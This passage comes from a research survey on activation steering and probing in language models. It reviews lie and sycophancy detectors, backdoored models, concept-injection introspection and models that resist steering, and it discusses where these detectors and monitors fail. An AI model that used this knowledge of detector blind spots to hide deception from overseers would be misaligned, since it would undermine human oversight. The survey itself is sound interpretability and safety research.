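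The prompt also affects whether a direction carries over. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. But such questions sometimes improved transfer between tasks. With them, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual tasks, where it had done poorly without them. Asking the model to judge correctness may make it compute something more similar across tasks. The prompts used to extract a direction should resemble those in its final use, as Tan and colleagues' tests of steering with changed system prompts also suggest.

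These results are consistent with a general truth direction in capable models, but one that covers fewer tasks than the early work suggested. According to Poulis and colleagues, Ying and colleagues (2026) proposed a spectrum, with some truth directions that work across many kinds of truth and others that work for only one. That fits the results better than either a single universal direction or a separate direction for every task.

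### A rebuilt honesty detector

A monitor must also avoid flagging text when nobody is lying. Levy (2024), in *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, rebuilt Zou et al.'s (2023) honesty detector on Mistral 7B and tested it on everyday requests written by GPT-4. The detector separated requested lies from requested facts well, but it also responded when the model made up answers to unanswerable questions, such as the ingredients of a potion that doesn't exist.

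But the detector also responded to fiction, computer code and simple reasoning, even when the model's answers were correct. It responded much more strongly to a program that printed "do as i say" than to one that printed "hello world". Replacing "dollars" with a made-up word in a subtraction problem also triggered it, and it tended to classify negative answers as dishonest. Levy suggests that it detects when the model is doing something other than recalling a fact, which was a good way to tell lies from truth in its training data.

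Levy tried to fix this by adding pairs in which fiction counted as honest and a lie as dishonest. A logistic regression classifier trained on the larger dataset stopped responding to fiction and still separated lies from facts. Principal component analysis and the mean difference could not do both, probably because fiction and lies differ in many ways unrelated to honesty. A trained classifier can ignore a large difference that doesn't help with both kinds of pair, but an average includes it.

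The improvement did not extend to reasoning and code, where the new detector still raised false alarms. Levy had trained it to exclude fiction, but it had not learned what distinguishes lying in general. Adding examples of every other harmless activity might work if there were only a few kinds, but a general-purpose chatbot handles too many to list with confidence. The test sets were small and Levy judged many results by inspecting individual replies, so the study is better evidence that these false alarms exist than of how often they occur.

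### Deception and sycophancy probes

Later work has found similar limits for deception and sycophancy, two concepts that safety monitors would need to recognise in many forms. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained a probe on each of five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets and tested it on the others, using Llama 3.2 3B. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. Transfer between the deception datasets was also uneven, though they did not divide as clearly into groups.

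The two sycophancy groups could reflect two different behaviours that are both called sycophancy, or differences in how the datasets were written. Mahadik and Skapars leave this open. In either case, a probe's success on one sycophancy dataset is weak evidence that it would work on a dataset from the other group.

They improved transfer by giving the probes fewer inputs. For deception, they had the model answer questions as 16 characters, including a spin doctor, a whistleblower and an ordinary assistant, and averaged its activations for each character. They found the three directions along which these averages varied most, and trained new probes on only each activation's positions along those directions. A probe with three inputs is much less able to learn accidental features of a dataset than one with thousands. The new probes did better on most transfers between datasets, but sometimes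 did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Combining deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes transfer between the two behaviours. The main patterns held in a model with 8 billion parameters, but many of the test sets had only 22 to 40 examples.

Even a truth probe that caught every false statement would miss some deception, because a speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026) makes this point in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and reports that some open models can reliably mislead this way.

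The largest of these studies, *Did You Lie?* (2026), varied the reason for lying. It tested four detectors on 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that had been prompted to lie. According to the summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), all four worked better on more capable models. This agrees with the trend Bao and colleagues found for truth directions.

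The researchers then trained 13 models to lie. They checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that each one believed the opposite of what it told the user, since a model that has simply learned a false fact isn't lying. On these models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. *Did You Lie?* concludes that existing detectors can't support confident claims about when a model is lying.

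This contrasts with the steering results of Herbster and colleagues, whose honesty vector from the original Llama model still helped to expose behaviours that later training had taught the model to hide. The two studies used different models and different measures of success, so they don't directly contradict each other. The detection result is still a serious problem for auditors, because prompted lies are easy to collect as training data, but success on them is weak evidence that a detector will work on a model that learned to deceive during training.

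## Whether results repeat across model families

Most of the steering results so far come from a few open models, mainly versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Researchers normally extract a new vector for each family, so they test whether the method works again, using a different vector. In the widest test, Da Silva and colleagues tried steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters. They counted 14 families, treating successive generations of Llama, Qwen and OLMo as separate. All the models came out before 2025.

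### Function vectors and task vectors

Two of the tested methods use a vector to represent a task rather than a trait such as honesty. A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot, cold" and "tall, short", it will usually follow "big" with "small". Both methods compress the examples into one vector and insert it while the model reads a prompt containing only the new word. If this works, the model gives the opposite without any examples in its prompt.

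A function vector comes from attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. A researcher builds it in four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts with ten examples of the task each, and average the output of every head.
2. Run the model on prompts whose examples are random pairs and so don't reveal the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, see how far the correct answer recovers, and repeat this for every head.
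3. Add up the averages of the heads that helped most.
4. Multiply the sum by a steering strength and add it to the activation at one layer.

A task vector is simpler because the researcher only has to choose the layer. It is the model's activation at that layer after a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the activation in the new prompt instead of being added to it.

Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation between English and four other languages. They divided each model's accuracy with the vector by its accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations that reached each level.

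| Method | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The full search covered eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, or 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers. Da Silva and colleagues kept the best score for each combination, measured on only 50 test words, so some of the successes are probably luck. They describe the figures as optimistic. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations never reached half the accuracy that five examples give.

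Task vectors generally worked better in larger models, and they worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Among smaller models, GPT-J 6B did reasonably well on every task, while Qwen 2 7B failed on many. Function vectors showed almost no pattern across models, except that they did badly at translation out of English in many of them. They worked about as well in OLMo 2 as in the first OLMo, but especially poorly in Gemma 2 27B, the largest Gemma tested. Chat training improved function vectors on average but often made task vectors work worse.

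The function vector method assumes that a few attention heads carry the information about a task. This held for GPT-J, the model that the method's inventors studied most closely. On the capital cities task, using 2 of its 448 heads nearly matched its best result. Mistral 7B needed 128 of its 1,024 heads before the vector had any real effect on the same task, and results kept improving up to 512 heads.

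Da Silva and colleagues examined whether design features, such as the number of layers and heads or vocabulary size, could explain why results differed between models, and found no clear pattern. The models also differed in their training data and methods, which the researchers could not vary one at a time, so the differences in results remain largely unexplained.

These results don't transfer directly to honesty or sycophancy vectors, because neither method subtracts a negative example. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) came closer to the usual method by subtracting the average activation on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with examples. Nadaf tested the resulting vectors on 12 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and a chat version.

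The vector worked for some tasks in all six models, with accuracy of at least 0.82 for past tenses and 0.84 for plurals. Accuracy for capitalising a word was 0.41 to 0.87 in Llama and Gemma but at most 0.09 in Mistral. The largest difference was in naming the broader category a word belongs to, such as "animal" for "dog", where base Gemma scored 0.90 and base Llama 0.09.

Steering worked best on tasks that a model could do without it, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. This suggests that the vectors draw on existing abilities, although the correlation is partly expected, because accuracy with steering includes questions the model would have answered correctly anyway. The vectors almost never lowered a model's average accuracy on a task, but Nadaf reported results for the best layer and strength in each case, which makes a drop unlikely.

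### A gain that came partly from answer length

The third method that Da Silva and colleagues tested, DoLa, compares the next-word probabilities implied by an early layer with those from the last layer, and favours words whose probability has risen in between. It doesn't use a concept direction. The original study reported that DoLa raised Llama 7B's score on one TruthfulQA measure, the share of the total score that goes to correct answers, from 0.41 to 0.64.

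That calculation added up raw scores as though they were log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra word can only lower an answer's total. DoLa's raw scores were all positive, so longer answers scored higher, and in some TruthfulQA questions the correct answer is the longest. With proper probabilities, the score rose only to 0.52. Da Silva and colleagues also reproduced the inflated result without DoLa, scoring 0.62 when they shifted the ordinary model's logits to make them all positive and added them up in the same way.

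With the correct calculation, only one of the nine other models, Pythia 6.9B, gained much on this measure, but its accuracy on a second test of factual knowledge fell from 51% to 48%. Most of the others hardly changed, and Qwen 2 72B dropped from 0.63 to 0.46.

Under the original scoring, DoLa appeared to raise the scores of all seven smaller models to between 0.60 and 0.65. A researcher who reused the scoring code on more models would have missed the mistake and concluded that the gain repeated across families.

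### A stable ranking with unequal effects

These differences between models can be consistent with the finding of Tan and colleagues that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Their evidence was that behaviours had a similar order of steerability in different chat models, and the order can be the same even if steering is much stronger in one model than in another. An operator could use the ranking to choose which behaviour to try first but would still have to measure the effect in the new model.

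The two studies also used different kinds of tasks. Tan and colleagues steered chat models' answers to questions about personality and opinions, which all of the models could answer either way. Da Silva and colleagues asked for specific correct words, and a model may lack the ability the vector is meant to elicit. Nadaf found that even the ranking of tasks can change between models. Steering worked well for plurals and past tenses in every model, but the broader-category task was among the best in one base model and among the worst in another.

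The same setting can also fail across models within a family. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt) in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found no single intervention that worked across a whole family without breaking the model.

This evidence fits the case-by-case view better than the representation view, which predicts success once researchers extract a new vector and search again for the right layer. Da Silva and colleagues did both for every model and still had many failures. A supporter of the representation view could answer that a vector for a task such as translation is not a vector for a concept. Testing that answer would require repeating the 36-model comparison with contrastive activation addition and a fixed set of behaviours.

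### Injected concepts

Many groups have repeated an experiment that tests whether a model can detect that someone is steering it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised it in 2025 and describes it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The researcher adds a vector for a concept such as "oceans" to the model's activations and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, a later re-examination, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength.

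*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) re-runs existing introspection experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. Many models deny having mental states, which affects how they answer questions about injected thoughts. Outsiders cannot inject vectors into the closed models that are the most plausible candidates for introspection. In Shiller's view, the companies that own those models now have to show that their models differ from open ones.

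The basic effect appears in other model families. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (商傳媒, 2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of cases and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when no concept had been injected.

A model steered with an "oceans" vector tends to mention oceans whatever the question is, so it can name the injected concept without having identified anything. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that noticing an injection and naming the concept depend on different mechanisms.

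A model may report noticing an injected vector only because a large disturbance can make it more likely to say "yes" to any question. The absence of false alarms doesn't rule this out, because false alarms are measured on trials without an injection. The right control is to inject the vector and ask an unrelated question whose answer should be "no". *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" fully explained the apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B. *Introspection or entropy?* ran a similar test and argues that current open models don't meet the criteria for introspection.

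However, a shift towards "yes" does not explain every result. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and the model's answers to unrelated control questions shifted less than its answers about injection. When the prompt explained how a model might have access to its earlier internal states, the model reported 39.9% of the injections, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also carried up to 52% of the maximum possible information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected.

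Another explanation is that models detect anomalies in general, without detecting that these are internal. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reach this conclusion in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, after finding that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from tampering with their input.

Results for the same model can also depend on what counts as success. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026) tried many injection strengths and several layers and found no case that met Lindsey's strict definition. Lederman and Mahowald's 31.7% for this model counts reports of an injection, whether or not the model could say what was injected.

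The ordinary steering effect, in which the model talks about the injected concept, repeats across families. The ability to notice the injection varies with the model, the prompt and how noticing is defined, and it has several explanations that don't involve introspection.

### Will newer models resist steering?

If models can notice steering, they might also learn to counteract it. The 2026 post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that single-vector steering may soon fail for this reason. Steering works only within a range of strengths. The model recovers and answers as usual if steering is too weak, and its output becomes incoherent if steering is too strong. As models get better at recovering, the lower limit should rise towards the upper one until no usable strength is left. This would matter for safety testing, where some researchers steer models to make them less aware that they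 are being evaluated.

The post tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models by asking them what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while steering with the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk". It also gave the steered models five simple coding questions to measure how much the vector damaged them. Smaller models began to answer "owl" while they could still write code, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two more questions, tested only on the three smaller models, the usable range again shrank as the models grew.

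This is weak evidence about steering in general. The test used three questions and one simple method, and the first vector did not include the correct answer, "falcon". The post's author thinks a specific false fact is probably an unusually hard target. The author also suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make one vector less able to override them even if the model did not notice the steering. A reader who had steered Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters by a different method reported no clear decline with size.

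McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of recovery in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them towards unrelated topics. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into many features. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began by describing body positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and turned to the probability question while the steering was still on.

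Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of its steered answers, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track when it went off-topic raised its rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Steering with ordinary contrastive vectors instead of autoencoder directions gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

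Much of this recovery seems to be a reaction to the text already in the response. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, and its restarts succeeded far more often. Steering therefore made recovery harder. But on-topic text alone accounted for only about half of the improvement after a restart, so the model may also have been counteracting the vector in some other way.

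McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of size, architecture and training. The models also differed in how many layers came after the steered one and could undo the disturbance. Llama 3.3 70B, steered at layer 33 of 80, had 47 layers left, while Llama 3.1 8B had 13. Steering the 70B model at a later layer would show how much this matters.

Training can also make a model better at noticing steering. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model that had detected only 1.2% of injected concepts, and it learned to detect and name them reliably. But a model that notices steering may still fail to resist it. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted its answers more often, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed.

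Other results show that larger and newer models still respond to steering. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the average effect grew about 3.4 times between the 160-million and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, though these are small models from 2023. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two models in October 2026. Activation steering could produce strong effects at the right strength, but no method beat a prompt once side effects were included. These side effects also differ from model to model.

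The honesty vector from Herbster and colleagues is the clearest counterexample, because it worked on Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes recovers from off-topic steering. It also worked on Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model. The type of steering may explain the difference. A vector for body positions conflicts with a question about probability, so the rest of the prompt keeps directing the model back to the question. An honesty vector doesn't change the subject.

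If so, resistance should appear first where a vector contradicts information in the prompt or facts the model has learned well. Steering a model to treat an obvious test as real use might be such a case, but *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests that a vague inference about being tested could be easier to override than a known fact. Its experiment covered only facts, so it doesn't show whether the usable range for steering beliefs about being tested also shrinks in larger models.

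## Whether the effect belongs to the concept or to any push of that size

Suppose a researcher tests an anti-sycophancy vector on questions in which the user has a fact wrong and wants the model to agree. If the steered model agrees less often, the vector may have reduced sycophancy, but there are two other possible explanations. The vector may only make "No" a more likely answer, whatever the user has said, which the researcher can test with questions on which "No" is wrong. It may also disturb the model so much that the user's opinion has less influence. Many unrelated vectors would then have the same effect, so the researcher can test this explanation by comparing the vector with null directions.

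### Matching the size of the push

A random vector of the same length is the usual null direction, but equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, because later layers respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match vectors by how much they change the model's output on unrelated text. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a vector v added at strength λ, the disturbance is

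$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\lambda v}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

where x runs over neutral prompts, p gives the unsteered model's probabilities over a span of 16 tokens, and p with the subscript λv gives the steered model's. The researchers searched for the strength that brought κ to between 0.09 and 0.11, separately for every vector. They did this without looking at the sycophancy results, so the search couldn't favour the real vector.

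### Three kinds of null direction

In the main experiment, Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B at layer 28 with a mean-difference vector against sycophancy. On 128 test questions, the vector raised the logit of the non-sycophantic answer relative to the sycophantic one by 4.23 on average. They compared this vector with three kinds of null vector, 320 of each.

The first kind is a random direction. Each number in z comes from a normal distribution, and dividing by the length of z gives a vector of length 1:

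$$v = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

This null is a random vector that matches the original only in size and is almost perpendicular to it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of dimensions. For activations with about 5,000 dimensions, that is 0.014.

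The second kind is a random mix of the activations' first eight principal components, which form the main activation subspace. With these eight as the columns of U, and w for eight random numbers, the null is

$$v = \frac{Uw}{\lVert Uw\rVert}$$

It moves the activations in a way that they commonly vary anyway, so it tests whether any such movement would change the answers.

For the third kind, the researchers rebuilt the steering vector from the same pairs after flipping a coin for each one. If d_i is the activation difference of pair i, and ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then

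$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i d_i$$

The texts, the model and the averaging stay the same, and only the consistent link between the positive side of each pair and the concept is lost. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a similar null, made by shuffling answer labels and refitting, alongside random directions that match the usual spread of activations. It treats the shuffled null as the stricter test because it shows whether the fitting procedure could produce the effect by itself.

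### Why a sign-flipped vector can resemble the real one

In the earlier constructed example of the mean difference, two pairs had differences of (4, 1) and (2, −1), with a mean of (3, 0). Flipping the sign of the second difference changes the mean to (1, 1), which still has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original. Flipping both changes the mean to (−3, 0), the original vector reversed.

One might expect this resemblance to vanish with more pairs, as the random signs cancel. They do cancel, but the whole vector shrinks along with the part that resembles the original. Let u be the direction of the real mean difference. The flipped vector's component along u has a typical size of the root mean square of d_i·u, divided by √n. Its total length is about the root mean square of the lengths of the d_i, also divided by √n. The cosine similarity is the ratio of the two, so √n drops out and the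 standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i\cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

In the Qwen3-14B experiment, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Luo and colleagues also simulated the flips for 21 combinations of dataset, Qwen model and layer. The standard deviations ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted them well (correlation 0.98).

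A is largest when the pairs agree. If all the differences were identical, A would be 1, and every flipped vector would lie along the original line. The sign-flipped null therefore separates real from fake vectors least well for the concepts with the most consistent pairs. Researchers can compute A from the stored activations without rerunning the model, and Luo and colleagues recommend reporting it with the result.

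### The permutation p-value and the result

The p-value compares the real vector's average effect, T, with the average effects of B null vectors:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null vectors with an effect of at least } T}{B + 1}$$

The added 1 counts the real vector as one of the possible draws, so p can never be zero. If none of 320 null vectors matches the real one, p is 1/321, or about 0.003. The researchers made three comparisons, so they applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by three. This gives 0.009, just under the 0.01 threshold they had fixed in advance. An initial run with 100 draws could not have passed, because its smallest possible corrected value was 3/101, or 0.03.

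The p-value for the sign-flipped vectors is valid only if both orders within a pair would be equally likely when the concept has no effect.

| Null vectors | Effect that 5% of draws exceed | Draws that beat the real vector (4.23) | Corrected p-value | Draws with cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
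| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The vector beat the first two kinds of null and narrowly failed against the third. The four sign-flipped vectors that did better all had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real one, so they were nearly copies of it. Luo and colleagues kept the negative verdict, as their plan required, but losing to near-copies is weak evidence that the effect is unrelated to the concept.

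The random vectors had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's 4.23. A random vector is as likely to come up as its exact opposite, so any effect that changes sign when the vector is reversed should average out to zero. The 1.12 must therefore be a shift that happens whichever way the vector points. Without the random vectors for comparison, researchers would have attributed the whole 4.23 to the concept.

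Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 null vectors by their cosine similarity to the real vector and found that directions well away from it also had large effects.

| Average cosine similarity to the real vector | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Direction clearly matters, because the effect changes sign when the vector is roughly reversed. But a vector 73° away from the real one still had almost three-quarters of its effect. Beating random directions shows only that a vector does better than those in the row at 0.00, and many quite different vectors would pass the same test. These averages mix the three kinds of null and cover one behaviour at one layer of one model.

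The plan also required the vector to do better than the nulls on the questions where steering worked worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, and the vector failed against all three kinds of null. Luo and colleagues don't know how large an improvement this test could detect, so they treat the failure as inconclusive.

In a later experiment with 999 null vectors of each kind, another vector, which makes the model continue English text in French, passed all the tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for reducing toxic language passed them all only in DeepSeek. None of these results is robust to a small violation of the assumption about the order within pairs.

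### Correcting facts or contradicting the user

None of the three nulls can detect a bias that all the pairs share. In the pairs used to build the sycophancy vector, the non-sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". Flipping signs breaks the link with both "No" and the concept, so a vector for saying "No" could also outperform the sign-flipped null.

Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They reused the vectors for Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong, the result a typical steering paper would report. In three of the four, it lowered that score when the user was right. In those three cases, the vectors seem to have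 made the models contradict the user rather than correct mistakes.

Qwen was the exception when the researchers scored complete answer choices. But DeepSeek did better than Qwen when three people rated the models' written replies. Steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right, while Qwen's rate rose by less than 2 points. Almost all the replies hit a limit of 64 tokens, so longer answers might have given a different result. Still, the disagreement shows that even a test with both kinds of user can depend on how the researchers score the answers.

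### The cross-rule transfer audit

Testing a vector where the model already does well can also expose a bias towards one label. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) built an audit on this idea in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. Their main example is Llama 3.2 1B judging whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", while "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". The model answered "entailment" every time. It was right about nearly all the statements that follow and wrong about all 4,957 contradictions.

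The researchers subtracted the average activation on failures from the average on successes and added the result at layer 13 of 16. Accuracy on the contradictions rose to 100%, with no new errors elsewhere. However, they added the vector only to the types of question whose answer is "contradiction", so a vector that only made the model output that word would have scored just as well.

The audit removes this advantage in four steps:

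1. Find related types of question that use the same answer labels and on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
2. Add the vector to every one of those questions, without selecting the ones that need it.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy and count how many errors consist of the label that the vector was meant to encourage.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, count the vector as a repair of the model's reasoning. If it drops sharply and most of the errors are the target label, count the vector as a label bias.

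On 500 questions whose correct answer was "entailment", the vector reduced Llama's accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. The steered model answered "contradiction" to all 298 questions it got wrong. A vector extracted by principal component analysis reduced accuracy almost as much, to 44.2%. On ordinary sentences from an established dataset, another vector reduced accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4%.

Yuan and Vlachos also compared the vector with a logit bias, which adds 3 to the target label's logit without changing the activations. The two should be nearly equivalent if the vector, once the model's final matrix converts it to logits, mainly raises one label above the other. With the same restriction to contradiction questions, the logit bias also reached 100%. The two methods had identical accuracy on three other reasoning benchmarks, though each test used only 100 questions.

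The most direct evidence comes from varying where the vector was added. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. Adding the vector only at the label kept the whole improvement, while adding it only during the reasoning had no effect. The vector therefore probably didn't repair the reasoning.

Yuan and Vlachos's results conflict with their claim that no strength of push fixed the contradictions without ruining the other answers. They report 100% accuracy on the source dataset at strengths between 0.25 and 1. Accuracy falls to 68% only once the strength reaches 1.5, which is the strength used in the audit. The dataset contains both kinds of question, so if those figures are right, a weaker push fixed the contradictions and kept the other answers correct.

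The audit also has only one fully valid model so far. Qwen 3.5 9B answered 45.2% of the entailment questions correctly before steering, when the requirement was 95%. The example is also extreme, because the model's successes and failures matched the two labels almost perfectly. Balancing the labels in the pairs beforehand removes most of this problem, although the steerability bias found by Tan and colleagues remained after such balancing.

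Passing the audit is weaker evidence than its fourth step implies. A vector with no effect would leave accuracy above 95%, so a pass is informative only if the vector also improves answers to the questions it was meant for. In their checklist for steering studies, Yuan and Vlachos also recommend reporting results with and without restricting the vector to chosen questions, comparing the mix of answer labels before and after steering, and including a plain logit bias as a baseline. Where the weights are available, they recommend measuring the cosine similarity between the vector and the label directions in the model's final matrix.

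### The answer-basin hypothesis

A vector can also track the answer the model is already most likely to give, whatever that answer's label. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that many directions for correctness, safety and social bias do this. An answer basin is the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer, such as different solutions that reach the same number. Its mass, m(a), is the total probability of those continuations.

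According to the hypothesis, directions that seem to represent a concept track these masses. If correct answers usually have the larger mass, a direction for mass will look like a direction for correctness, and the two can be told apart only when a wrong answer has the larger mass.

Yu and colleagues trained two sets of probes on correct and wrong answers, always with the correct answer as the positive example. They trained the first set on questions where the model strongly preferred the correct answer, and the second on questions where it strongly preferred the wrong one. They then used the probes to pick answers to new questions and compared the results with a baseline that picks the answer whose words have the highest average log-probability. The first set beat this baseline and the second fell below it in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets.

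They also trained probes to rank the answer with the larger mass higher, using pairs in which both answers were wrong. Although their training included no correct answers, these probes picked the correct answer to a set of school science questions 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 65% for the baseline.

For steering, the hypothesis predicts that a vector pointing towards larger masses will widen the gap between the answers. Suppose a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.3 as the capital of France. Such a vector would then boost "Lyon" more than "Paris", even if it was built to favour correct answers. Yu and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety, where the same vector gave the larger gain to whichever answer the model already preferred, whether or not it was correct.

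If this holds more widely, it would help explain anti-steerable inputs, since steering is most needed on questions where the model prefers the wrong answer. It also fits Braun's observation that vectors generalise best when the model already shows the behaviour. A direct test would group the inputs in the multiple-choice studies by which answer the unsteered model prefers and check whether the reversals occur mostly in one group.

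A supporter of the representation view could accept all these results. A model has no access to a dataset's answer key, so a truth direction can only represent what the model takes to be true, and a model usually gives that answer the most probability. Telling a model to lie would distinguish the two accounts, because the false answer becomes the likely one although the model may still represent it as false. A direction that tracked probability mass would then be useless for detecting lies. Yu and colleagues didn't test this case. They used base models without chat training, and many of their experiments had fixed lists of answers.

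### A backdoor probe that did no better than chance

Comparison with random directions can also show that a plausible vector has no special effect. Anthropic reported in a post that simple probes can detect backdoored models, also called "sleeper agents". Building on this, Harabor and colleagues made a direction from the six questions in the post and steered 16 backdoored models along it, but it worked no better than random directions.

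A direction built from the trigger worked better, so steering could affect these backdoors to some extent. But someone who downloads a possibly tampered model would not know the trigger. The trial also showed that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Without the random directions, any backdoor that happened to fail under steering could have been mistaken for evidence that the probe worked.

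### Concept vectors that beat their nulls

Several studies, however, have found that the effect is specific to the concept's vector. Raj also compared the mean-difference vectors with three kinds of control: random vectors of equal length, vectors from sign-flipped pairs, and random vectors matched by KL divergence. The comparison covered 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength, all fixed before the final test. On new questions, the real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while each kind of control averaged close to zero.

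The averages may understate the effects of the null vectors, because the effects of a vector and its opposite largely cancel. How often a single null vector does as well as the real one matters more, but Raj drew only 20 null vectors of each kind per setting. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, and Raj treats these comparisons as descriptive. The consistency across models and behaviours is still good evidence that the size of the push alone doesn't explain the effect.

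Simple concepts give even clearer results. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. A concept passed if its vector made words for Paris more likely relative to words for a control such as Tokyo, the Tokyo vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither. In the five Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, between 71% and 100% of 24 concepts passed. The average effect was also clearly positive in each of the five largest models. In Llama 3.1 70B, steering multiplied the odds of the target over the control by about 90.

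A second concept vector is a better control than a random one, because it comes from the same procedure and disturbs the model in a similar way. But the size of the push still mattered, because the same raw strength moved activations by 12% to 27% of their length in different Qwen3 models, which made larger models look easier to steer. Wu and colleagues removed this false trend by setting the strength as a fraction of the activation's length and choosing the layer and strength on separate concepts. The effect also shrank when the push was too strong.

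But the Paris test is open to Yuan and Vlachos's objection. The test counts words for Paris, and the best layers in the Qwen3 models were about four-fifths of the way through, where a vector can act almost directly on the logits. A plain logit bias on those words would also pass the test. In one example, the steered model turned a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower, which suggests a broader effect, but a few sample texts can't show how common this is.

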